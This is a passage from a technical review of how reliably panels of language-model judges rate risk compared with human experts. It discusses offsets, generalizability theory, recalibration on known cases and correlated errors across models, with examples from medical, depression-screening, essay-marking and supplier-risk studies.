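In the paper, the judges below their peers' mean were closer to the experts because the whole panel scored too high. Over all five texts, Claude scored 0.24 points above the experts, GPT-5.1 0.27, Perplexity 0.46, Grok 0.67 and Gemini 0.68. The strictest members of such a panel are closest to the reference unless they score too far below it. In the supplier study of Pinto and colleagues, the whole panel scored too low, so the most generous model was closest. This was ChatGPT, which scored 1.22 points above the mean of the other four models. A hospital that removed the model furthest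 from its peers would have removed ChatGPT and increased the panel's gap to the professionals from 1.66 to 1.90 points.

The Visa figures need some caution. Wang and colleagues describe ten separate scoring runs for each judge and text, but in their printed prompt they instruct the judge to do all ten runs itself and report the mean and standard deviation. Scores produced this way aren't independent, and the model may make up a plausible summary, so the small standard deviations in the paper are poor evidence that the judges are stable. Three of the 25 totals also differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points from the mean of the five criteria they are supposed to summarise, although correcting them leaves the overall gap at 0.46.

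### Weights that match the experts

If some models rate too generously and others too strictly, a weighted average might cancel out these biases better than an equally weighted one. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on medical advice in Rwanda. Their 524 cases were based on questions from community health workers, with answers by several language models and local clinicians. Six Rwandan doctors rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including the likelihood and severity of harm. Five models, which were different from or newer versions of those that wrote the answers, then rated the same answers on the same criteria, with four examples of human scores in the prompt.

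A model counted as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude matched them on four criteria, MedGemma (a medical model from Google) on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was much harsher than the doctors overall, and Gemini was much more lenient.

The equal-weight average of all five models matched the doctors on only one criterion, while three of the models each matched them on more. When the models' offsets don't cancel, the average can fail a criterion that one of the models passes.

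Williams and colleagues then chose weights to bring the average as close as possible to the doctors' scores. The version that minimised the sum of the absolute errors gave Claude a weight of 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16, and left out the other two. It matched the doctors on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. The version that minimised the squared errors gave most of the weight to Gemini and a little to GPT-5, and matched the doctors on four.

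One extra criterion is a small gain, particularly because the weights were fitted and tested on the doctors' scores for the same eleven criteria. Weights that suit those eleven might do worse on other criteria or on next year's questions. The two methods also selected very different models from the same data, which suggests that eleven criteria are too few to show which weights are best.

Averaging did help when the language changed. Most of the cases were in English, and 108 were in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, for which models have much less training material. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's ratings were 0.24 points further from the doctors' ratings than in English, GPT-5's 0.12, Gemini's 0.10 and Claude's 0.05, while GPT-OSS's were 0.13 points closer. MedGemma and Gemini became more lenient and the other three harsher, so the changes largely cancelled out, and the equal-weight average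 stayed almost exactly as far from the doctors' ratings as in English. This consistency could be useful to a hospital that wants the same standard in two languages, although the standard was wrong on ten of the eleven criteria in English.

### Errors that no weights can remove

One of the criteria in Rwanda asked whether an answer avoided bias based on age, gender, ethnicity or similar characteristics. The doctors saw such bias in some of the roughly 3,000 answers, but the five models gave virtually every answer a perfect score. Any weighted average of the models' scores would therefore also be perfect for virtually every answer, and none of the three averages that Williams and colleagues tried matched the doctors on this criterion.

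The models did better on the related question of whether an answer took local conditions into account, so the failure was narrower than a general lack of knowledge about Rwanda. The spread was close to zero, so it would not have alerted a human reviewer.

The models also tend to give longer answers higher ratings, though the size of the effect varies widely. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.20 for the doctors and for GPT-5, by 1.98 for GPT-OSS, by 2.57 for Claude and by 3.38 for Gemini. The prompt for all the models included an instruction to ignore length. Claude and Gemini together have 83% of the weight in the most successful average, so that average probably overrates long answers and underrates short ones, even on criteria where its mean equals the doctors' mean.

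Language models can agree fairly well with one another but less with doctors, and a user who sees only the models' scores cannot detect this difference. Williams and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.53 for pairs of models, 0.32 for pairs of doctors, and 0.22 for pairs of one model and one doctor.

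### How good the human reference is

Doctors whose agreement with one another is 0.32 are an unreliable standard for judging the models, and the security professionals agreed no better. The professionals' ratings of the same answer had an average standard deviation of 2.44 points. With fifty people, the standard error of each human mean is about 0.35, so chance in the choice of people can't explain a gap of 1.66 points. But a professional picked at random would typically be 2.44 points from the human mean, whereas the models' average is typically 1.74 points away. If the human mean were the right answer, the hospital would make smaller errors on average with the five models than with one professional. However, the models' errors would nearly always make a supplier look safer than it is, while the professional's would go in both directions.

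The mean human rating also depends on whom the researchers ask. Pinto and colleagues recruited through social networks and personal contacts. Only 21 of their 50 participants worked in information security, and most of the others worked in general IT. The 32 senior and expert participants gave an average rating of 3.87, and the other 18 gave 3.12. For the incomplete software inventory, the two groups' means were 6.22 and 4.33. The models' average for that item was 4.26, which is about 2 points below the senior and expert mean but within 0.1 points of the other group's.

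Overall, ChatGPT's ratings were 0.95 lower than the senior group's and 0.20 lower than the other raters'. The second difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32), although the text of the paper calls every difference significant. The paper also states that more experienced people rate more consistently, but the standard deviation was 2.41 in both groups. The more experienced raters gave higher ratings, but it is unknown whether their ratings were more accurate.

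In Rwanda, pairs of doctors discussed any scores that differed by more than one point, with a third doctor to help them. Williams and colleagues dropped the 18 cases on which a pair couldn't agree, which left the 506 reported in the original benchmark, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. This process produces a cleaner reference than a plain average of independent opinions, but it removes some of the hardest cases. Nobody recorded the scores before the discussion, so we can't tell how much the doctors disagreed at first. The benchmark describes the six raters as senior doctors, though four of them had three years of clinical experience.

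The doctors also favoured answers by fellow clinicians. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for these answers as for those by models. Gemini favoured its own family more than any other model did, with a figure of 1.66. Perhaps the clinicians' answers were better in ways that only a local doctor would recognise, or perhaps the raters liked a familiar style. A model with neither the knowledge nor the preference would get the same low agreement score in both cases, so the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

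A model can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with one another. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), four people with backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience sorted 206 messages into six kinds of mental-health crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or panic, or into "no crisis". Their average agreement with one another was a kappa of 0.55, while GPT-4o mini's agreement with them was 0.65.

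A model can agree with experts better than they agree with each other simply because its ratings are less erratic. Suppose each expert's rating is a common view plus some independent noise, and the ratings of any two experts have a correlation of 0.55. A rater that returned the common view without noise would have a correlation of 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with each expert. Higher agreement therefore shows that the model is close to the experts' common view, but the experts could still all be wrong about the same message.

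The measure of agreement also matters, especially for averages. In another part of the same study, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had models rate chatbots' replies to people in crisis from 1 ("harmful") to 5 ("fully appropriate"). One option was to average three models' scores, and they compared the result with two experts' ratings. They measured, among other things, how often the scores fell within one point of the experts'. This is a lenient test on a five-point scale, and it favours averages because they tend towards the middle. A rater that always answered 3 would pass whenever an expert gave a 2, 3 or 4. If the experts rated a reply 1 and three models gave it 1, 2 and 3, the models' average of 2 would also pass, even though it would move the reply out of the harmful category. The researchers also measured how often the models rated too high and too low, which is more useful for a safety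 check.

The *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* compared freely downloadable models with experts on German clinical texts. The models differed most from the experts where the experts were unanimous, so disagreement among the experts can't excuse those differences. Replacing the expert panel with a model changed 57% of the ratings and left about 10% of the major or critical errors undetected. More detailed scoring rules made most of the models agree less with the experts. The audit tested models one at a time, but averaging their ratings would not remove whatever errors they share on the unanimous cases. Unanimous experts can still be wrong, but a hospital would need good evidence before it preferred the models' ratings in those cases.

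### Ratings and outcomes

Ratings must be compared with outcomes to show whether people or models are closer to the actual risk, and fictitious companies and simulated requests for advice have no outcomes. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for payments, which do. They used four years of worldwide transaction data to score 39 merchant categories on fraud, disputed payments and refunds, then checked whether the categories each model had named as riskier had higher scores. The models had seen only the category names.

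The rank correlations between the models' risk ratings and the transaction data were 0.77 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini, 0.61 for Grok, 0.56 for GPT-5.1 and 0.49 for Perplexity. The Perplexity correlation could be due to chance. All five models rated grocery stores at the lowest risk level, and some rated categories with low actual losses at the highest.

Wang and colleagues conclude that good scores from judges and experts predict accuracy. Claude ranked first on all three measures and Perplexity last. GPT-5.1's explanations ranked second in both the experts' scores and the judges' average, but its risk levels ranked fourth against the transaction data. Each correlation is based on only 15 categories, so the order of the middle three models could easily change with another selection. GPT-5.1 was also one of the two judges closest to the experts. Judging explanations as an expert would and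 knowing which merchants cause losses may be separate abilities. If so, a hospital that chose models by their agreement with its auditors would be testing only the first.

The transaction data could also have shown whether averaging improves ratings of risk itself if all five models had assigned a level to the same categories. Their average could then have been compared with Claude's 0.77. But each model chose its own 15 examples, and many categories received a level from only one model.

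## Reliability studies: how much a score depends on the model

A reliability study measures how much a score depends on the choice of model. Several models score the same cases, and the researcher calculates how much of the variation comes from the cases and how much from the models. Unlike a comparison with human experts, this doesn't require a reference rating for every case. The method, generalizability theory, comes from psychological and educational testing, where Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972).

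### Splitting the variance

The hospital's three audited companies illustrate the calculation. Model A scored the records supplier 3, the payroll firm 2 and the courier 1. Model B scored them 5, 7 and 3. The six scores average 3.5. The payroll firm's mean is 1 point above that average and model B's mean is 1.5 points above it, so from these differences alone we would expect B to give the payroll firm a 6. B gave it a 7. The extra point is the interaction, the part of a score that is specific to one pairing of model and case.

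The six interactions are 0.5, −1 and 0.5 for A, and −0.5, 1 and −0.5 for B. Their squares sum to 3, and dividing by the 2 degrees of freedom gives an interaction variance of 1.5. The variance of the three company means is 1.75, and subtracting the interaction's share, 1.5/2 = 0.75, leaves a company variance of 1. The variance of the two model means is 4.5, and subtracting 1.5/3 = 0.5 leaves a model variance of 4. Because each model was run only once, the interaction variance includes chance variation between runs.

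Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the formulas that turn such variances into a measure of reliability. If $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between cases, $\sigma_m^2$ the variance between models and $\sigma_{cm}^2$ the interaction, the dependability of an average over n models is

$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\dfrac{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{cm}^2}{n}}$$

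Averaging the ratings of n models divides the variance that comes from the models by n but does not change the variance between cases. In the example, this raises dependability from 1/(1 + 5.5) = 0.15 with one model to 1/(1 + 1.1) = 0.48 with five. The hospital would need 22 models to reach 0.8, a common standard for an acceptable score.

A second measure, the generalizability coefficient, leaves out $\sigma_m^2$. As Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, explain, a difference between raters' means is the same for every case, so it doesn't affect the order of the cases. The coefficient also shows what a perfect correction of every model's offset would achieve:

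| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores (dependability) | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Offsets removed (generalizability coefficient) | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Three companies and two models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern is typical of panels whose models differ mainly in their offsets.

Both measures treat the models as a sample from a larger group that the hospital could equally well have used. Narrowing that group raises the result without any change in the data. In Brennan's example of essay marking, dependability rises from 0.68 to 0.86 when the examiner generalises only to the essay topics actually set. A hospital that always used the same five models, and cared only about their average, could call that average perfectly dependable apart from variation between runs. Neither measure detects bias that the models share, so highly dependable scores can still be wrong.

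### The depression study

The most thorough study of this kind concerns depression risk. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) used recorded interviews with 189 adults who had first completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms over the previous two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 24, and a score of 10 or more is a positive screen, meaning that the person should have a fuller assessment. Of the participants, 57 screened positive.

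Eleven freely downloadable models filled in the questionnaire from the transcripts. Lin used five instructions: the questionnaire's own wording, one assigning the model a psychiatrist's role, one assigning it the participant's role, one to use every hint including tone, and one to count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported. The models read either the whole conversation or the participant's words alone. They answered with digits, with letters from A to D, or with the same letters in reverse order, and some configurations asked for a single total instead of eight symptom ratings. Combined with two rules for turning the models' answer probabilities into a score, these choices produced 880 raters. Lin registered the hypotheses and fixed the analysis code before comparing any output with the questionnaires.

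No participant got the same screening result from all 880 raters. One participant with a questionnaire score of 5, well below the threshold, screened positive with half of them.

Lin analyzed the variance in scores from the 330 raters that summed eight symptom ratings from the full answer probabilities. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. The interaction of model and answer format explained another 15.8%, because switching from digits to letters changed scores by different amounts in different models. The interaction of participant and model explained 8.1%. Even if every component that involves the participant counted as information about the participant, the total would be only 31%.

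The variance between models was at least 1.9 times the variance between participants, whichever developer's models Lin removed. This makes it less likely that a few very weak models produced the result, which was a possibility because the smallest had about a billion parameters. In 86 new interviews, with automatic transcripts and a fully automated interviewer, models explained 26.2% of the variance and participants 13.0%.

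### What averaging did for dependability

| Models | Wordings | Answer formats | Dependability | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

These figures from Lin average over both versions of the transcript. With only one version, dependability rises from 0.11 for a single configuration to 0.53 for all eleven models, five wordings and three formats. Even with those 165 ratings per person, just over half of the variance in the score reflects differences between people.

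The average rating from eleven models, using one wording and one format, has a reliability of only 0.32, because the wording and format shift all the models' ratings up or down together. Lin's variance components imply that even an unlimited number of such models would reach only 0.39. Giving every model the same prompt, as is usually advised, makes their scores comparable but also turns any effect of the wording into a shared bias. The hospital could instead write several prompts and give all of them to every model.

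The last column is much higher because it ignores offsets, which were the main problem. The eleven models' typical offsets from the questionnaire ranged from −0.8 to +7.3 points, and nine were positive. The mean offset is about +3.9, so an equal-weight average of these models would still overstate depression by roughly 4 points on a 24-point scale.

### How many people, and which ones

A common measure of a screening tool is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive screen gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin compares two models with almost the same AUC, Qwen2.5 7B (0.81) and Mistral 7B (0.80). Out of 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive on the questionnaire, a typical Qwen configuration flags 24, including 8 false alarms, and misses 14 of the 30. A typical Mistral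 configuration flags 80, including 51 false alarms, and misses 1.

AUC cannot show this difference because, like correlation, it does not change when a rater's scores are all offset by the same amount. Across the 880 raters, the offset explained 91% of the variation in the share of people flagged. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of offset meant about 13 more people flagged per 100. Lin points out that part of this relationship is built in, since the offset and the share flagged both summarise the same scores.

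Two raters can disagree about how many people to flag or about which people. Suppose one flags 24 people out of 100 and the other flags 80, including all of those 24. They disagree about 56 people, and the different totals alone force all of that disagreement. If 3 of the stricter rater's 24 were instead people whom the other passed, the two would disagree about 62 people, of which 56 would come from the totals and twice 3 from the choice of people. In general,

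$$\text{disagreement}=|p_A-p_B|+2\min(a,b)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares that the two raters flag, a is the share that only A flags and b the share that only B flags.

Among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two randomly chosen raters disagreed on about 40% of participants. Of that disagreement, 38 percentage points were unavoidable because raters flagged different numbers of people. The remaining 2.3 points don't show that the raters agreed on who was most at risk, because a rater that flags 80 people out of 100 will include almost any other rater's top 24, however it ranks them. Lin therefore also had every rater select its highest-scoring 30% of participants, matching the share who screened positive. The raters whose scores used the full answer probabilities still disagreed on about 18% of participants, and any two of them shared only about 70% of their selections.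 With one plain configuration per model and no selection for accuracy, raters disagreed on 25% of participants.

When a hospital has a fixed number of places for further assessment, the choice of people matters most, and correcting offsets cannot change that choice. Offsets are the main concern for a hospital that acts on everyone above a cut-off.

### Recalibration compared with averaging

Because offsets caused most of the disagreement, Lin tested how much a small set of known cases could reduce it. In each of 200 random splits, Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to select raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 and to reset each rater's threshold, then tested the raters on the remaining participants. Lin added these analyses after the confirmation study, so they are exploratory.

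| Recalibration rule | Two raters disagree | Accuracy | Positive screens found (median rater) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, threshold of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% |
| Subtract the rater's mean offset | 18% | 75% | 39% |
| Match the share of positive screens among the 40 | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Keep at least 80% of the positive screens among the 40 | 27% | 68% | 78% |

Matching the share of positive screens halved disagreement and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. In the new interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%. The remaining 21% is close to the disagreement between raters that select equal numbers of cases, as expected if it arises because the raters rank cases differently.

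Accuracy overstates how useful these raters are, because about 70% of participants screened negative and a rater that flagged nobody would be right about 70% of the time. The uncorrected raters did worse than that, and the corrected ones did 5 points better. The rule that subtracts the mean offset ties for the best accuracy in the table but misses most of the people who need help. A hospital that considers a missed case worse than a false alarm might reasonably prefer the last rule in the table, despite its lower accuracy.

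A majority vote of the recalibrated raters was right 78% of the time, and 80% in the new interviews. Pooling hundreds of raters added only 3 to 5 points beyond recalibration alone. The vote found 58% of the positive screens, compared with 55% for an average single rater. Averaging the raters' scores, instead of taking a vote on their yes-or-no decisions, might give a somewhat different result.

Calibrating each rater's scores with 40 known cases also has limits. Lin had predicted that this would at least halve the gap between the raters that flagged the most and the fewest people, but the gap shrank only from 100 to 58 percentage points. The corrections also did not work equally well on the new interviews, where 34% of participants screened positive. Subtracting the old offsets cut the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, while the old matched thresholds flagged 37%.

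### Deferring the cases on which raters disagree

A panel can also pass difficult cases to a person. Lin set aside participants on whom fewer than 80% of the recalibrated raters agreed. The majority's accuracy was 86% on the remaining 71% of participants, compared with 78% on all participants.

Most of this gain comes from removing hard cases. Single raters were correct for about 83% of the remaining participants, so pooling accounts for only 3 points. The remaining group also had a smaller share of people at risk. On average, the test participants included 45 positive and 104 negative screens, and the deferral rule kept 24 of the positives and 82 of the negatives. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 77% of that group. The majority's lead over flagging nobody was about 8 points before deferral and 9 after it. In the new interviews, the lead grew from about 14 points to 16.

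The rule deferred 21 of the 45 positive screens but only 22 of the 104 negatives. Among the people it did not defer, the majority vote found 56% of the positives, or about 13. If a clinician assessed all 43 deferred people and made no mistakes, the total found would rise to about 34 of 45, compared with 26 for a majority vote without deferral. If nobody assessed them, the total would stay at 13. Even with perfect review, around 11 people with positive screens would be missed because at least 80% of the raters wrongly rated them negative.

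The models in this study had at most 21 billion parameters, because the licence for the interviews required Lin to run them locally. They also answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked participants better, but their thresholds remained unstable. Qwen2.5 14B, which had the highest median AUC, flagged between 1% and 82% of participants depending on the configuration. Leading commercial models may do better, but nobody has yet repeated the study with them. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so it is unknown whether they would have disagreed less than the models did.

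### The same analysis for essays

Sunkavalli's pre-registered audit of essay marking used larger, mostly commercial models. Twelve of them each marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Most of them also marked 1,400 English essays.

The twelve models' mean marks for the Brazilian essays ranged from 189 points below the human reference to 30 above it, a spread of 219 points. Eleven models were below the reference, and the mean offset was −88. But each model's marks had a similar correlation with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

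The essays themselves account for 60.1% of the variance in the Brazilian marks, the models' offsets for 16.7%, the interaction of model and essay for 14.3%, and repeated runs for 7.8%. From these components the dependability of other designs follows:

| Design | Dependability |
|---|---|
| One model, one run | 0.60 |
| One model, five runs | 0.64 |
| Three models, one run each | 0.82 |
| Five models, one run each | 0.88 |

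Five calls to different models thus improve reliability far more than five calls to the same one. Sunkavalli reports a dependability of at least 0.80 for a single run of nine of the twelve models, but that figure compares each model only with itself. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that scores from one model with one prompt contain no variation between scorers, so no statistic calculated from them can show how much the scores depend on the scorer. The eight symptom ratings from Lin's raters were highly consistent with one another, but this consistency had almost no relation to AUC (a correlation of 0.02). Agreement between different wordings of the same request correlated much more strongly with AUC (0.71).

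Recalibration helped with essays too. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct each model's mean offset reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and 10 essays were enough for most of that reduction. At a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter.

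Adding a constant doesn't correct a model's scores when the offset changes along the scale. On two of the four English essay sets, the models scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. One of the other sets showed no such pattern, and the other showed the opposite. If a panel of models compressed its risk ratings toward the middle, correcting its mean would still leave the most dangerous cases rated too low.

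Sunkavalli also looked for halo, the tendency for an overall impression to affect the scores for separate criteria. The planned comparison suggested slightly more halo in the models than in trained human markers, but in a later check that used the same criteria for both, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two humans. Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo. This could matter for risk matrices, because when a model rates likelihood and severity in one reply, one rating may influence the other, and multiplying them would then count the same impression twice.

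### Changes between runs and versions

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between runs for some models more than others. Lau had five models score a company chatbot's answers ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1, for relevance, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the Gemini model's scores almost stopped varying and the two GPT models' scores varied less. The two Claude models' scores varied nearly as much as at temperature 1, and one of them became less stable on completeness. The average scores hardly changed. Sunkavalli likewise found that temperature moved no model's mean mark by more than 9 points out of 1000. A lower temperature can therefore reduce the number of repeated runs the hospital needs, but it does not correct an offset.

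For a few questions, Gemini at temperature 1 sometimes scored accuracy as 1 and sometimes as 0. Averaging those runs would produce a score that the model rarely or never gives. The models also had disagreements that repeated runs cannot remove. Both Claude models scored one answer close to 0 for relevance and accuracy because it described business tools instead of the chatbot's own abilities, while most of the other models scored it highly.

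New versions of a model brought larger changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same developer, and severity differed in all five, by 19 to 133 points. The largest drop was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, while another pair rose by 125 points. Averaging reduces the effect of such changes as long as the hospital doesn't update several models at once. In a panel of five, a 133-point change in one model moves the average by about 27 points. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

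Even the same model can make different decisions when different software runs it. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its screening decisions changed.

### From essays and chatbot answers to risk ratings

The numbers from these studies do not carry over to risk ratings, because dependability varies with how much the cases differ. Sunkavalli chose essays from across the full range of marks. If the variance in their true quality had been a quarter as large and the models had disagreed just as much, a single model's dependability would have been 0.27 instead of 0.60. Dependability is therefore likely to be low for a hospital whose suppliers mostly give similar, reassuring answers, even if the models are good.

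The hospital also can't borrow an offset from another study. The depression raters mostly scored too high, while the models in the supplier study by Pinto and colleagues scored too low. Sunkavalli found that replacing five separate marks with one overall mark for the same essays shifted some models' severity by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks.

More detailed questionnaires only partly solve this problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments of AI systems' answers to test questions. Each system's score is an average over many questions, as a supplier's rating may be. More questions reduce the error from individual answers, but if a judge tends to favour one system, that tendency affects every question and stays in the average. Only more judges can reduce it. On MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot questions, the generalizability coefficient for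 a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions it marked. The limit rose to 0.80 when Anand excluded three judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, so the result depends heavily on which models count as reasonable choices.

Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.99, although the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. The hospital could ask which of two suppliers is riskier, presenting each pair in both orders. That would help it decide which supplier to audit first, but it would not show whether either supplier's risk is acceptable.

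Recalibration is harder when the outcome is rare. Forty participants in the depression study included about twelve who screened positive. If 2% of suppliers have a breach each year, a random sample of forty has a 45% chance of containing none, and the hospital would then have no breaches to match its threshold to. It would need several hundred suppliers with known outcomes, or it would have to use auditors' ratings instead, which are uncertain.

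## Controlled tests of panels and of rules for combining scores

A hospital with too few audited suppliers to recalibrate its models might hope to use a larger panel or a better rule for combining scores instead. Researchers have tested both ideas on tasks that already have many human answers, so they can count a panel's mistakes and compare rules on the same data. In most of these tasks, the models give a label or a preference, so applying the results to risk scores requires some care.

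### Three small models against one large one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that later papers often cite. The researchers compared GPT-4, the judge most researchers used at the time, with a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In the question-answering tasks, each judge decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the panel's verdict was the majority vote. In a test that ranked chatbots, the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers averaged because three judges often produced no clear majority.

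| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 | 0.861 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The first three columns show agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa), and the last shows the correlation with a ranking based on users' votes. The panel scored higher than GPT-4 in all four and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. It also reduced favouritism. On one set of questions, each judge's scoring was most lenient for its own answers, while the panel's estimates of the models' accuracy were closer to the human ones.

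GPT-4 was a weak baseline on the first task, though. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed almost three quarters of the gap to the panel. The chatbot ranking appears to cover only nine systems. If so, the panel misordered 4 of the 36 pairs and GPT-4 misordered 6. The panel's lead over its own best member is much smaller than its lead over GPT-4, and on HotpotQA, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

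### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran a larger test with nine models from seven developers. The main task used pairs of sentences from two collections, MNLI and SNLI. The models had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In a third collection, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 cases from each collection. A hundred people had labelled each case, and their most common answer counted as correct.

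| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two judges' errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

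The effective number of votes comes from applying the formula in the theory section to whether each judge was right or wrong. On MNLI, five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, and the other four add only 0.22. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature hardly changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

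To predict the accuracy of independent judges, Kohli tabulated how often each judge gives each label when the correct label is, for example, "neutral", with separate tables for cases with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators. A simulation then drew each judge's vote at random from its own table, 10,000 times per case, and took the majority each time. Each simulated judge is as accurate as the real one, but the simulated judges are wrong on the same cases only as often as the three levels of disagreement would predict.

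No real panel could be expected to reach the predicted 94%, because many of the cases are ambiguous. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI cases. If 55 people read a sentence one way and 45 the other, nine models that all side with the 45 count as making a shared mistake. Even people look dependent by this measure, as Kohli estimates that ten randomly drawn annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 clearest cases.

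Agreement among models is less reliable than it looks. All nine judges gave the same label in 319 of the MNLI cases, and 29 of those labels, or 9.1%, were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Agreement was still informative, since the majority label was right in 91% of the unanimous cases and 63% of the others. A hospital could reasonably send suppliers with a wide spread of scores to a reviewer first, but it should also check some on which every model agrees.

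Newer models give similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The panel's effective number of votes was 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 on the same three collections. On a fourth task, deciding whether online comments are toxic, it was 1.68 for a slightly different panel of 32 models.

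Li and colleagues also compared the share of judges that chose each label with the share of people who chose it. This is closer to averaging scores than taking a majority is, because a share is an average of zeros and ones. The 32 judges' shares were about as accurate as those of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn people on the three collections, and 1.5 people on the toxic comments. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raises the first three figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

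Adding a constant to the judges' shares would have corrected very little of this error, because the average difference between their shares and the people's shares made up only 11%, 5% and 0.1% of the squared error. In the supplier study by Pinto and colleagues, the shared offset made up 91%, so adding a constant would have corrected most of the error.

### Models from different developers

The evidence suggests that mixing developers, as hospitals choosing a panel are usually told to do, helps only a little. On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different developers. The models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven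 developers, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tend to fail on the same hard cases. Mixing helped more on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers and the correlation was 0.11 higher within a developer than between developers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

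On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, but accuracy mattered much more. The paper's regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different developers agree on 60% of their joint errors, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate agree on 74%. Models from different developers can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

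Their third dataset is the closest to risk ratings. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, five models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent raters, and adding more models could not raise that figure above about 1.5.

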